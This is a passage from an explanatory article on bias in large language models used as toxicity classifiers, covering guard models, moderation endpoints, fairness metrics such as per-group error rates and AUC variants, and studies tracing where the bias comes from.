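# Bias in Large Language Models Used as Toxicity Classifiers, and the Safety Problems It Causes

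## How language models came to judge toxicity

A toxicity classifier is a program that labels or scores text for toxicity. Text is toxic, roughly, if it is rude, hateful or threatening enough to harm people or drive them out of a discussion. Websites use these classifiers to decide which comments to hide or send to a human moderator, and AI companies use them to clean the text their models learn from and check what those models write. For years, most classifiers were small programs trained only for this task. Increasingly, they are large language models, the general text-predicting systems behind products such as ChatGPT. These models can apply rules written in ordinary English.

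Both generations flag harmless text by or about some groups more often than others and miss more of the abuse aimed at certain groups.

### What counts as toxic

Much of the research borrows its definition of toxicity from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that launched a free scoring service called Perspective API in 2017. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hate speech is a narrower category that attacks or demeans people for a characteristic such as race, religion or disability. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the developer guide to the company's scoring service, classifies hateful content about chess players as harassment because they are not a protected group. Offensive language is hurtful, derogatory or obscene, whatever its target.

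Even an ordinary comment can fit some of these definitions better than others. In *"HOT" ChatGPT*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2023) gave gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, a comment by someone who hated masks but had bought a respirator for a trip. It ended, "Fuck masks, but fuck covid more." They defined each term and asked how likely the comment was to be hateful, offensive and toxic. The model returned 0.2 for hateful, 0.7 for offensive and 0.8 for toxic. All three answers are defensible, because the comment attacks no group of people, its language is obscene, and some readers might well leave the discussion over it.

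Jigsaw's definition was also less settled than it looks. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the public wording requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, whereas the people who labelled Perspective's training data could call a comment toxic on either ground alone. They also cite evidence that removing toxic posts from social media feeds makes users spend less time there, which fits poorly with a definition based on toxicity driving people away.

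### One comment from start to finish

The mask comment illustrates the steps. First, the classifier receives the text, usually without context. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of its input, with no information about who was speaking, to whom, or what came before. An insult therefore got the same score between friends as between strangers.

A language model also needs an instruction. Li and colleagues used a few sentences that asked for a score between 0 and 1, defined the term, and told the model not to explain its answer. A platform with detailed rules would send the comment with a policy prompt, which states its moderation rules in ordinary language. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written for a model trained by the company to follow such prompts, recommends four parts: an instruction on how to answer, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate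 violations from permitted content, and a few labelled examples of borderline content.

Policy length is a constraint. According to the same guide, a policy works best at around 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), although the model can handle far more. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's. When they asked two models to cite the Bluesky rules behind their decisions on one set of posts, each model cited only about half of the 177 rules.

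Next comes the output. The model may simply write a label or a number, as ChatGPT did. Researchers who can see the model's word probabilities have another option, which DeepMind's researchers used in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), their report on a model called Gopher. They asked a yes-or-no question about the comment and compared how probable the model made each answer as the next word:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

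If "yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "no" has 0.10, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.75.

To turn a score into a decision, someone has to pick a threshold, the score above which a text counts as toxic. Li and colleagues tested several thresholds against crowd workers' labels and settled on 0.7 for hateful and offensive content but 0.9 for toxic content, because ChatGPT called comments toxic so readily. The mask comment scored 0.8, so it counts as toxic with a threshold of 0.7 but stays up with one of 0.9. Hartmann and colleagues report that researchers using Perspective often chose thresholds such as 0.7 ad hoc and did not always disclose them.

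Jigsaw scaled Perspective scores to a dataset that was half toxic, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that a comment has an 80% chance of being toxic. Real feeds are far less toxic than that dataset. In a random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% unsafe.

The last step is to act on the result. OpenAI lists filtering the content, sending it to a reviewer and intervening with the account as possible actions. It advises developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block content.

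### Errors, and when they amount to bias

A false positive is harmless text that the classifier flags, and a false negative is toxic text that it lets through. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), a paper on reviewing people's conversations with AI assistants, notes that for the operator, missed violations leave harmful content undetected, while false positives take up reviewers' time. On a public platform, a false positive can also get an innocent person's post removed. Raising the threshold generally produces fewer false positives and more false negatives, so choosing a threshold partly means deciding which mistakes to tolerate.

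Language models can wrongly flag far more comments than they miss. Li and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 3,481 comments, mostly on political news, from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Five crowd workers had labelled each comment, and the majority vote served as the reference. When ChatGPT was asked the question in the same words as the workers, it caught 96% of the comments they had called toxic, but it also flagged 48% of those they had called non-toxic, leaving aside answers too vague to count. Only 39% of its toxic verdicts matched the workers' labels. A stricter prompt that demanded a bare yes or no cut the flagging of non-toxic comments to 29%, but ChatGPT then caught only 86% of the toxic ones. The paper's headline figure of roughly 80% agreement with the workers largely obscures this imbalance.

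Five crowd workers' judgments do not settle whether a comment is toxic. In the journal version of the study, Li, Fan and colleagues (2024) explain that they wanted to compare ChatGPT with the current practice of buying labels from crowd workers, not with a ground truth. The comments were also not a random sample, because an earlier team had selected them with a machine-learning model to raise the share of toxic ones. Toxic comments are rarer in an ordinary feed, so with the same error rates, the share of flags that were correct would be even lower than 39%.

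Bias here means errors that fall more heavily on some groups than on others, so frequent errors alone are not evidence of it. For example, two classifiers might judge the same 1,000 harmless comments, 50 of which mention Muslims. Classifier A flags 10% of both the comments that mention Muslims and those that don't, which makes 100 false positives, 5 of them on comments that mention Muslims. Classifier B flags 40% of the comments that mention Muslims and 2% of the other 950, which makes 39 false positives, 20 of them on comments that mention Muslims. Classifier B is far more biased, but anyone who compared the two on overall accuracy would choose it because it makes far fewer mistakes.

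### Three kinds of language-model classifier

Language models judge toxicity in three forms. A prompted model is a general-purpose model asked in plain words to judge a text. A guard model is a language model trained specifically to label text as safe or unsafe. A moderation endpoint is a company's online service that returns harm scores for text a customer submits.

| Kind | Takes in | Returns | Who sets the definition |
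|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model (ChatGPT, Gemini) | Text plus an instruction or policy prompt | Whatever the prompt requests: a label, a score, an explanation | Whoever writes the prompt |
| Guard model with built-in rules (Llama Guard, ShieldGemma) | Text | A safety verdict under the built-in categories | The developer |
| Guard model that follows a policy (gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral) | Text plus a policy or question | A label, with reasons if requested, or a score | Whoever writes the policy |
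| Moderation endpoint (OpenAI's) | Text or images | An overall flag, plus a flag and a 0–1 score for each of 13 categories | The company |

The two kinds of guard model appeared roughly one after the other. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma came out with their own lists of harms. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a newer design in which the operator writes a question about a safety concern and the model returns a single continuous score for the content. But *Iris Content Guard*, one of the newest models, returns to a fixed policy learned in training, because processing a long policy prompt for every item costs money.

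The sources also disagree about where the older models belong. Hartmann and colleagues describe Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as taking their definition from a policy prompt, while OpenAI calls them "prebaked". The Bluesky test favours OpenAI's description, at least for Llama Guard 4. Majumdar and colleagues measured performance by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that really broke the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the model flagged):

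F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 1. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.14 on the random posts, while the general-purpose model Meta built it from scored 0.44. Supplying Bluesky's full policy did not eliminate the difference.

Customers who use a moderation endpoint can change the score threshold but not the definition of toxicity. The underlying model can also change, and OpenAI warns that policies based on its scores may then need recalibrating. OpenAI also acknowledges in its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) that the model may be biased towards certain demographic attributes.

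A comment may pass through more than one classifier. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) reports that running a large model on every post is often too slow and expensive, so platforms tend to save it for hard cases such as sarcasm and cultural nuance. OpenAI runs small classifiers first to pick out relevant content. If a small classifier misses an abusive comment, the comment never reaches the larger model, and improving that model will not help catch it.

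### From Perspective to prompted models

Early filters matched comments against lists of bad words, which ignored context and missed new slang. Perspective used a classifier trained on human-labelled comments. It was free and fast, and it eventually covered 18 languages. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment sections. By 2023, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used it to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data, according to Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023).

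Jigsaw itself reported Perspective's bias early on. In the company's tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, apparently only because it contained an identity term, a word that names a social group.

DeepMind's Gopher, a general language model with 280 billion parameters, gave an early indication of how well such models could do the same task. The researchers showed it 20 comments with yes or no labels, half of them toxic, and then tested it on 10,000 comments from CivilComments, a public dataset. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Gopher reached about 0.76, where guessing gives 0.5, and the smallest models in the same family did no better than guessing. *Scaling Language Models* cites an AUC of 0.97 for Perspective. That figure comes from Perspective's own documentation, so the comparison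 is only rough, but the researchers also judged Gopher well below classifiers trained for the task. They had not tried to find the best prompt wording or examples.

The researchers then checked how Gopher classified comments about particular groups. It was poor at telling harmless comments about Muslims from toxic comments in the rest of the data, so it tended to mark text about Muslims as toxic. It made the opposite error with atheists, tending to mark toxic comments about them as harmless. A prompted model therefore showed bias between groups before the method worked well.

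By 2023 ChatGPT could classify toxicity from an instruction, without labelled examples, although it flagged far too much. In a more recent study of Bluesky, Majumdar and colleagues labelled 4,000 posts by hand and gave several models the platform's policy. On the 1,000 posts chosen at random, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60, with a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67, and GPT-5.6 reached an F1 of 0.41. Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22 because it caught only 12% of the unsafe posts, although all its flags were correct. Adding detailed rules to the bare category labels helped, roughly halving how often the models flagged posts.

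The random sample contained only about 27 unsafe posts, a rate of 2.7%, so a handful of different decisions would shift those scores noticeably. "Unsafe" covered sexual and graphic images as well as rude or intolerant text. The advantage over Bluesky's system is large enough to take seriously, but nearly half of the posts that Gemini 3.5 flagged in the random sample were harmless by the researchers' labels.

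Perspective shuts down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites evolving AI capabilities and falling demand for a standalone tool, and it offers no help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues assess several possible replacements. Detoxify is a conventional open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, and its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities. The others are OpenAI's endpoint and guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. The closure therefore pushes many users towards language models. They will have to choose new thresholds, since a score of 0.7 from Perspective may not mean the same as 0.7 from another system.

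## How bias in a toxicity classifier is measured

Measuring bias means comparing a classifier's mistakes across groups. An auditor, usually an outside researcher, collects comments, labels each one toxic or harmless, records which groups it mentions, and runs the classifier on every comment. The auditor can then calculate bias with several measures, which can give very different results for the same classifier.

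In an invented example, a classifier judges 100,000 comments. Of the 10,000 that mention group A, 10% are toxic, compared with 5% of the rest.

| | Mention group A | Do not mention group A | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Toxic, flagged | 900 | 3,600 | 4,500 |
| Toxic, missed | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Harmless, flagged | 1,080 | 3,420 | 4,500 |
| Harmless, left alone | 7,920 | 82,080 | 90,000 |

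The classifier labels 94,500 of the 100,000 comments correctly, so its accuracy is 94.5%. A program that never flagged anything would have the same accuracy, because 94.5% of the comments are harmless.

### Error rates for each group

The most direct measures are two error rates for each group g:

false positive rate = harmless comments mentioning g that the classifier flags / all harmless comments mentioning g

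false negative rate = toxic comments mentioning g that the classifier misses / all toxic comments mentioning g

In the example, the false positive rate is 12% for comments that mention group A and 4% for the rest. The false negative rates are 10% and 20%, so the classifier detects 90% of the toxic comments that mention group A and 80% of the others. A classifier that gives higher scores to any comment that mentions group A would produce both gaps. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) call false positives over-moderation and false negatives under-moderation.

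An audit that reports only the false negative rate can make a classifier that flags too much look protective, and one that reports only the false positive rate can make a classifier that misses too much look fair. Classifiers with similar accuracy can also make different kinds of errors. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a range of models on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. Google's Gemma-2-9B and OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini had similar accuracy, 83% and 85%. But Gemma flagged 27% of the harmless items and missed 7.5% of the harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini flagged 6% and missed 25%.

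Neither rate measures the share of flags that are correct. In the example, the classifier flags 1,980 comments that mention group A, and only 900 of them (about 45%) are toxic. Among the other flagged comments, 51% are toxic. A moderator who reviewed only flagged comments would see this modest difference and could easily miss the threefold gap in false positive rates. The difference is modest because toxic comments are more common among those that mention group A, which raises the share of correct flags.

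These measurements require knowing which comments mention a group. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, paid crowd workers to label the groups mentioned in 450,000 comments. Such labels capture phrases like "same-sex marriage" that a list of identity terms could miss. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, built term lists from Wikipedia for some of their datasets and checked them against those human labels. They report 99.8% accuracy for references to straight people, but only about 0.3% of the comments contained such references, so a tagger that never applied the label would have been about 99.7% accurate.

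### The speech suppression ratio

Proebsting and colleagues wanted one number for how much more often a classifier wrongly flags text about a particular group. They divide the group's false positive rate by the rate for the whole dataset:

speech suppression of g = false positive rate of g / overall false positive rate

A value of 1 means that the group's rate equals the overall rate for the dataset. In the example, the overall rate is 4,500 / 94,500, or about 4.8%, so group A's ratio is 12% / 4.8%, or about 2.5. The other comments have a ratio of 0.84.

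Proebsting and colleagues chose a ratio over a difference because a ratio reveals disparities even when both rates are small and allows comparison between services that flag at very different rates. For services that return scores, they take each harmless text's highest score across all categories, then divide the group's median score by the median for all harmless text.

The ratio also doesn't show how high the false positive rates are. A group whose harmless text is flagged 0.5% of the time, against 0.2% overall, has the same ratio as a group with 50% against 20%. The overall rate also includes the group's own comments, which is why group A's ratio is only 2.5 although its false positive rate is three times that of the other comments. The larger the group, the more this moves the ratio towards 1.

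The measure is designed to exclude missed abuse, so a service that failed to flag any hateful text about a group would still do very well on it. The advantage is that the auditor needs only text that is clearly acceptable. Proebsting and colleagues could therefore use plot summaries of films rated suitable for 13-year-olds without paying anyone to label them.

### Comparing how often groups are flagged

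Demographic parity ignores whether the flags are correct. It compares the share of comments flagged in each group:

demographic parity difference = | P(flagged | group A) − P(flagged | not group A) |

A difference of zero counts as perfectly fair. In the example, the classifier flags 19.8% of the comments that mention group A and 7.8% of the rest, a difference of 0.12.

Demographic parity doesn't account for real differences in how much abuse mentions each group. In the dataset that Borkan and colleagues assembled, crowd workers labeled 8% of all comments as toxic, but 28% of those that mentioned gay people. In the invented example, a perfect classifier would flag 10% of the comments that mention group A and 5% of the rest, a difference of 0.05. Flagging comments by coin toss would show a difference of about zero, so demographic parity would rank it as fairer than the perfect classifier.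 If a platform forced the rate for group A down to 7.8%, it would miss at least 220 of the 1,000 toxic comments that mention the group, compared with 100 at present, even if every remaining flag were correct.

Achara and Chhabra (2025) audited four commercial services in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, using a random labeller as their "always fair" baseline. For OpenAI's endpoint, which then ran text-moderation-007, they report a demographic parity difference of 0.132 between comments about straight people and comments about other sexual orientations. They drew the comments from the same Jigsaw data, where 23% of comments that mention straight people and 28% of those that mention gay people are toxic, so some of the 0.132 may reflect a real difference in toxicity.

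They also used conditional statistical parity, which makes the same comparison among comments that share some legitimate factor L:

conditional statistical parity difference = | P(flagged | L, group A) − P(flagged | L, not group A) |

For L they chose comments that a separate language model had rated as negative towards the group mentioned. This makes the comparison fairer, provided that the second model is unbiased. If it rates neutral comments about gay people as negative, the comments about different groups are no longer comparable. The choice of L largely determines what is measured. If L is "harmless according to the labels", the measure is the difference in false positive rates, which is 0.08 in the example.

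One advantage of demographic parity is that an auditor can compute it on raw comments, without toxicity labels. A large difference in flag rates between groups is a reason to investigate further.

Thresholds affect all the measures described so far. When Achara and Chhabra raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, Perspective looked fairer and Google Cloud's service looked less fair, although neither service had changed.

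### Measures that do not depend on a threshold

The AUC avoids this problem because it measures only how often a toxic comment scores higher than a harmless one. Borkan and colleagues at Jigsaw defined three versions of it for each group. "Background" means the comments that do not mention the group.

subgroup AUC = AUC(harmless in group, toxic in group)

BPSN AUC = AUC(harmless in group, toxic in background)

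BNSP AUC = AUC(harmless in background, toxic in group)

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", where positive means toxic. A low BPSN AUC means harmless comments about the group often score higher than toxic comments that don't mention it, so false positives are likely. A low BNSP AUC points to false negatives.

The first version of Perspective shows why one AUC is not enough. On simple test sentences containing the word "homosexual", its subgroup AUC was 0.98, so it separated toxic sentences from harmless ones almost perfectly. But its BPSN AUC was 0.43, which means that a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) measures bias as the difference between AUCs computed separately for dominant and marginalised groups. That difference would have been close to zero for "homosexual" in Perspective,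 because the classifier ranked sentences containing the word well against each other.

An earlier attempt to put everything into one number was pinned AUC. It mixes a sample of comments about the group with an equally large sample from the whole dataset:

pinned AUC of g = AUC(sample of g + equal-sized sample of all comments)

Members of the Jigsaw team that introduced pinned AUC later advised against using it on real data. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) deleted half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" from a balanced test set and ran the Perspective model again. Pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, so the model seemed less biased although it had not changed. The score rose because pinned AUC is a weighted average of four other AUCs, and the weights depend on the proportion of toxic comments in each group. In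 real datasets, that proportion is almost never equal across groups.

The three newer AUCs don't have this flaw, but they register bias only when it puts comments in the wrong order. If harmless comments about a group all score 0.3 and other harmless comments score 0.1, while every toxic comment scores 0.9, each AUC is a perfect 1. A platform with a threshold of 0.2 would still flag every harmless comment about the group. To catch such shifts, Borkan and colleagues added the average equality gap, which compares comments with the same label. For toxic comments it is:

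average equality gap = 1/2 − P(a toxic background comment scores higher than a toxic group comment)

The measure runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Zero means neither set of comments tends to outscore the other, and a positive value means the group's comments tend to score higher. The same formula applied to harmless comments would detect the shift just described. It still would not detect a difference if the group's scores were more spread out but centred in the same place.

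AUC measures how well a classifier ranks comments by score, so it doesn't suit WildGuard, a guard model that Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, note returns only yes-or-no verdicts. Where scores do exist, AUC can improve while the most extreme scores become less reliable, so those scores deserve a separate check. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small conventional classifier with an overall AUC of 0.94, but its BPSN AUC was between 0.76 and 0.85 for comments mentioning Black, white, gay, Muslim or Jewish people. Giving rare groups more weight in training raised the BPSN AUC for comments mentioning white people from 0.78 to 0.88. But 3.8% of the harmless comments in that group now scored above 0.99, where none had before. A platform that automatically removed only the highest-scoring comments would have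 started deleting harmless ones.

### Changing only the group named

A counterfactual test takes a sentence, swaps the group it names, and checks whether the verdict changes. With scores, the measure is:

counterfactual gap = average of | score(text naming g) − score(same text naming h) |

When the classifier outputs plain labels, bias is measured as the share of pairs in which the two versions of a sentence get different labels. This method is useful because the auditor only needs to decide that both versions deserve the same label, not whether the sentence is toxic.

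Swapping one identity term for another can change more than the group named. "My parents threw me out for being gay" describes a familiar experience, but replacing "gay" with "straight" makes the sentence odd, so a different score might reflect that oddness more than bias. Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt on different runs. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness testing for generative models, recommends paired prompts with the randomness held fixed. Otherwise an auditor may mistake random variation for an effect of the group. The paper also points out that models infer group membership from names and hobbies, which swapping identity terms does not change.

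### HateCheck and other functional tests

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, the best-known set of such sentences. HateCheck borrows functional testing from software engineering. It gives a separate score for each thing a hate speech classifier should be able to do, instead of one score on a large dataset. The researchers reviewed earlier work and interviewed 21 staff at 16 organisations that deal with online hate, many of whom had been targets themselves. Several complained that classifiers flagged people for quoting hate in order to condemn it, so the researchers added a test for this.

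The suite has 3,728 short cases in 29 tests. Eighteen tests contain hateful text, such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other eleven contain harmless text that resembles it. For example, "I love immigrants" contrasts with "I hate immigrants", and "No Muslim deserves to die" tests whether the classifier handles negation. Most cases come from templates filled with each of seven groups in turn, so the suite also works as a counterfactual test.

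One of the models tested was a version of BERT, an early and much smaller language model, trained on labelled tweets. It classified only 35% of the template cases about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for the six other groups. Perspective, tested in December 2020, scored about 80% for every group. But it classified only 3.8% of the negated sentences correctly, a failure that an auditor would have missed by looking only at differences between groups.

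The total score is also a poor measure of a classifier. Since 69% of the cases are hateful, a program that labeled every case hateful would score 69%, higher than the two BERT models Röttger and colleagues tested, which scored 63% and 60%. They also warn against reading too much into a good result, because passing a test shows only that the classifier lacks that particular weakness.

Other researchers have since extended the method. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, but it leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) applied the multilingual tests to a prompted model.

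### Templates against real posts

Templates let an auditor write the same number of sentences about every group, with the same wording and the same share of hateful sentences. There is little doubt about the labels, and a gap between groups can't come from a difference in topic. Real posts lack these advantages, but they contain the language that classifiers have to judge.

Borkan and colleagues tested Perspective for bias on both synthetic and real data. The synthetic set had 77,000 template sentences covering 50 identity terms, and the real set had 1.8 million comments from online forums. Perspective performed worst on the same groups in both sets, but the real comments showed more bias and more variation between groups.

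Comment length also affects measured bias. Jigsaw tried to reduce Perspective's bias by adding training data, most of it short comments. The newer version improved on short real comments but changed much less across comments of all lengths. HateCheck cases average about nine words, so a team that relied on templates alone could declare a bias fixed when it persists in longer posts.

Real data may include too few comments about small groups to measure error rates reliably. Only 83 of the 20,000 comments in Surana's test set mentioned Jewish people. With so few, a measured error rate of 10% could easily be off by six percentage points in either direction. Surana excluded groups with fewer than 50 comments, including Hindus and atheists, because the estimates would have been too unstable.

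### Agreement, and who decides the right answer

Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. Here the judges are usually the classifier and the human labels:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each judge uses each label. In the invented example, chance agreement is 86.5%, so kappa is (0.945 − 0.865) / (1 − 0.865), or about 0.59. The program that never flags anything has the same accuracy but a kappa of 0.

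Chance and Chang needed this correction when they tested classifiers on 300 posts containing slurs. Members of the targeted communities had judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed, so labelling every post "reclaimed" would have been about 59% accurate. Only two of the setups they tested beat that, and kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Part of the disagreement may come from the test's design, because some guard models can't label a post "reclaimed" or "derogatory". Chance and Chang counted a verdict of "unsafe" from Llama Guard 3 as "derogatory", although the two are not quite the same.

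Kappa is still a weak measure of bias between groups because it combines false positives and false negatives into one number. In the invented example, the classifier wrongly flags one set of comments three times as often as the other, but kappa differs only slightly, at 0.54 for comments that mention group A and 0.60 for the others.

Every measure that uses toxicity labels depends on those labels being right, which Borkan and colleagues acknowledge is a significant assumption that doesn't always hold. Whether a joke is hateful or a slur is friendly depends on who is speaking and who is asked. If the people who label the comments share the classifier's bias, that bias disappears from the results. Suppose that the labellers in the example had wrongly labelled 540 of group A's 1,080 false positives as toxic. With no change in the classifier's verdicts, group A's measured false positive rate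 would fall from 12% to 6.4%, its suppression ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.5, and overall accuracy would rise to 95%.

Researchers often drop disputed cases. Röttger and colleagues left humour out of HateCheck because their interviewees disagreed about when it is hateful, and they removed any case on which fewer than four of five annotators confirmed the intended label. In one benchmark, Hu excluded the statements that people had rated in the middle of the toxicity scale. This makes the results cleaner, but it also removes many of the cases that human moderators find hardest. Hu also had two newer language models, gpt-5.5 and claude-opus-4-8, check a sample of 150 labels, and both agreed closely with the labels (kappa of 0.89 and 0.87). This agreement is evidence of consistency, but it can't reveal a bias that people and language models share.

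The dataset used in Chance and Chang's audit includes every annotator's answer without marking any as correct. The researchers still had to take a majority vote to calculate kappa, but they kept the share of annotators who chose each label for some comparisons. An auditor could also report the error rates separately for each group of annotators.

### What researchers test, and on which models

Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy reviewed 56 peer-reviewed studies of automated hate speech detection published between 2017 and 2025. Only 20 of them (35.7%) fully reported a fairness or bias analysis, according to a summary of the review in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026). Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones.

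Existing audits tend to lag behind the models in use. Chance and Chang's November 2026 paper tests GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3, both released in 2024. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (October 2026) uses an unusually large set of 182,172 comments covering 16 identity groups, but the model it audits for toxicity, Qwen2.5-7B, is also from 2024. Hu's main ranking consists of open models of similar age, with gpt-5.4-mini added only for reference. Majumdar and colleagues' Bluesky study, also from 2026, tested a newer model, GPT-5.6.

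Older open models are reasonable to audit because they are cheap to run and anyone can repeat the test on exactly the same version. But newer systems may have different error rates. With commercial endpoints, it can be unclear which version an audit covered. For example, Chance and Chang list OpenAI's as "omni-moderation-latest", a name that can point to a different model after an update.

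## Where the bias comes from

An audit can show that a classifier wrongly flags comments about Muslims more often than other comments without showing why. Bias can enter at several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict words in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. Safety training later teaches the model to avoid or refuse harmful content. A guard model also learns from example texts labelled by people or other language models. Whoever runs the classifier may then add a written policy.

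Finding biased text or labels alongside a biased classifier shows only a correlation. To show cause, researchers have to change one factor, hold the others fixed and see whether the classifier's errors change. They have done this for some factors, mostly with small or older models.

### Pretraining text

If a group's name often appears in abusive text, a model can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of abuse. The clearest demonstration comes from labelled training data, not pretraining. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) examined the 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages that Jigsaw had used to train an early toxicity classifier. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same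 proportion, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

On that data, a classifier that flagged every comment containing "gay" would be right more often than wrong.

To correct the imbalance, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages to the training data from Wikipedia articles that contained the over-represented terms. They matched the passages by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. For a control classifier, they added 4,620 random Wikipedia passages instead. They trained each version ten times, tested it on template sentences, and added up the gaps between each identity term's false positive rate and the overall rate. The balanced data cut this total by 29%, while the random data raised it by 5%. Accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed. The imbalance therefore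 caused part of the bias, although most of the gap between terms remained.

Their classifier was a small network with no pretraining, whereas a large language model learns associations with group names before it sees any toxicity labels. *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021) tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, by asking it 100 times to continue the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a". Of the continuations, 66 contained violent words such as "shooting" or "killing". For Christians, the share was 13% to 15%. The weapons and settings varied, which suggests that GPT-3 had learned a general association rather than memorised a few headlines. Abid and colleagues did not change the pretraining text, so they could only infer where the association came from. Writing a violent story is also a different task from judging a comment, although DeepMind's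 Gopher did tend to mark harmless comments about Muslims as toxic.

The text around a group's name can be negative without being abusive. *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) reports that Perspective scored "I am a person" at 0.08 and "I am a person with mental illness" at 0.62. Of the 4,889 comments mentioning mental illness in Jigsaw's public data, 21% were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Even after the researchers balanced the numbers of toxic and harmless comments, words about homelessness, guns and drugs appeared unusually often in the comments mentioning mental illness. They suggest that these associations contribute to the high scores, but they did not retrain a model to check.

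In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) varied the pretraining text. They took RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, and continued its pretraining separately on four collections: left-leaning news, right-leaning news, posts from left-leaning Reddit forums, and posts from right-leaning Reddit forums. Before this pretraining, they removed text that a classifier identified as hateful. They then trained all four versions on the same labelled hate speech. The table gives the versions' detection scores, out of 100, for hate speech aimed at five of the ten groups tested.

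| Added text | Black people | Muslims | LGBTQ+ people | White people | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.0 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 85.6 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.7 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 89.3 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

Both left-leaning versions were better at detecting hate against Black, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people than the right-leaning versions, which were better at detecting hate against white people. For example, only the left-leaning versions caught a post complaining about "race mixing with asians", and only the right-leaning versions caught a joke portraying priests as child abusers. The right-leaning Reddit version was the worst of the four at detecting hate against men, although Feng and colleagues describe right-leaning models as better at this.

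This is causal evidence because only the added text differed. But most of the gaps are only one or two points, and overall accuracy varied by 0.2 to 0.4 points between runs of the same setup. Scores for individual groups probably varied more because they rest on fewer examples. Since the researchers had already filtered out hateful text, removing hate speech from pretraining data would not be enough to prevent such differences.

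Later training on labelled examples may override some of what a model learned in pretraining. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found that reducing bias in a pretrained model may not help once developers train it further for a specific task, and that choosing the task's training data carefully was more promising. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) attributes most of the variation in bias to the later training data, in tests that included toxicity classification. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) tested reducing bias before this later training, on hate speech and toxicity. According to the survey *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), the early correction carried over but worked less well than correcting the final classifier directly.

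These results suggest that Dixon's remedy of adding harmless sentences that contain "gay" may do less for a language model than it did for Jigsaw's small network. Steed and colleagues found that simply changing how often words appear together in the later training data had no effect on a pretrained model. Pretraining may also matter more for a prompted model such as ChatGPT, which can judge toxicity without training on a dedicated set of labelled comments.

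### Human labels

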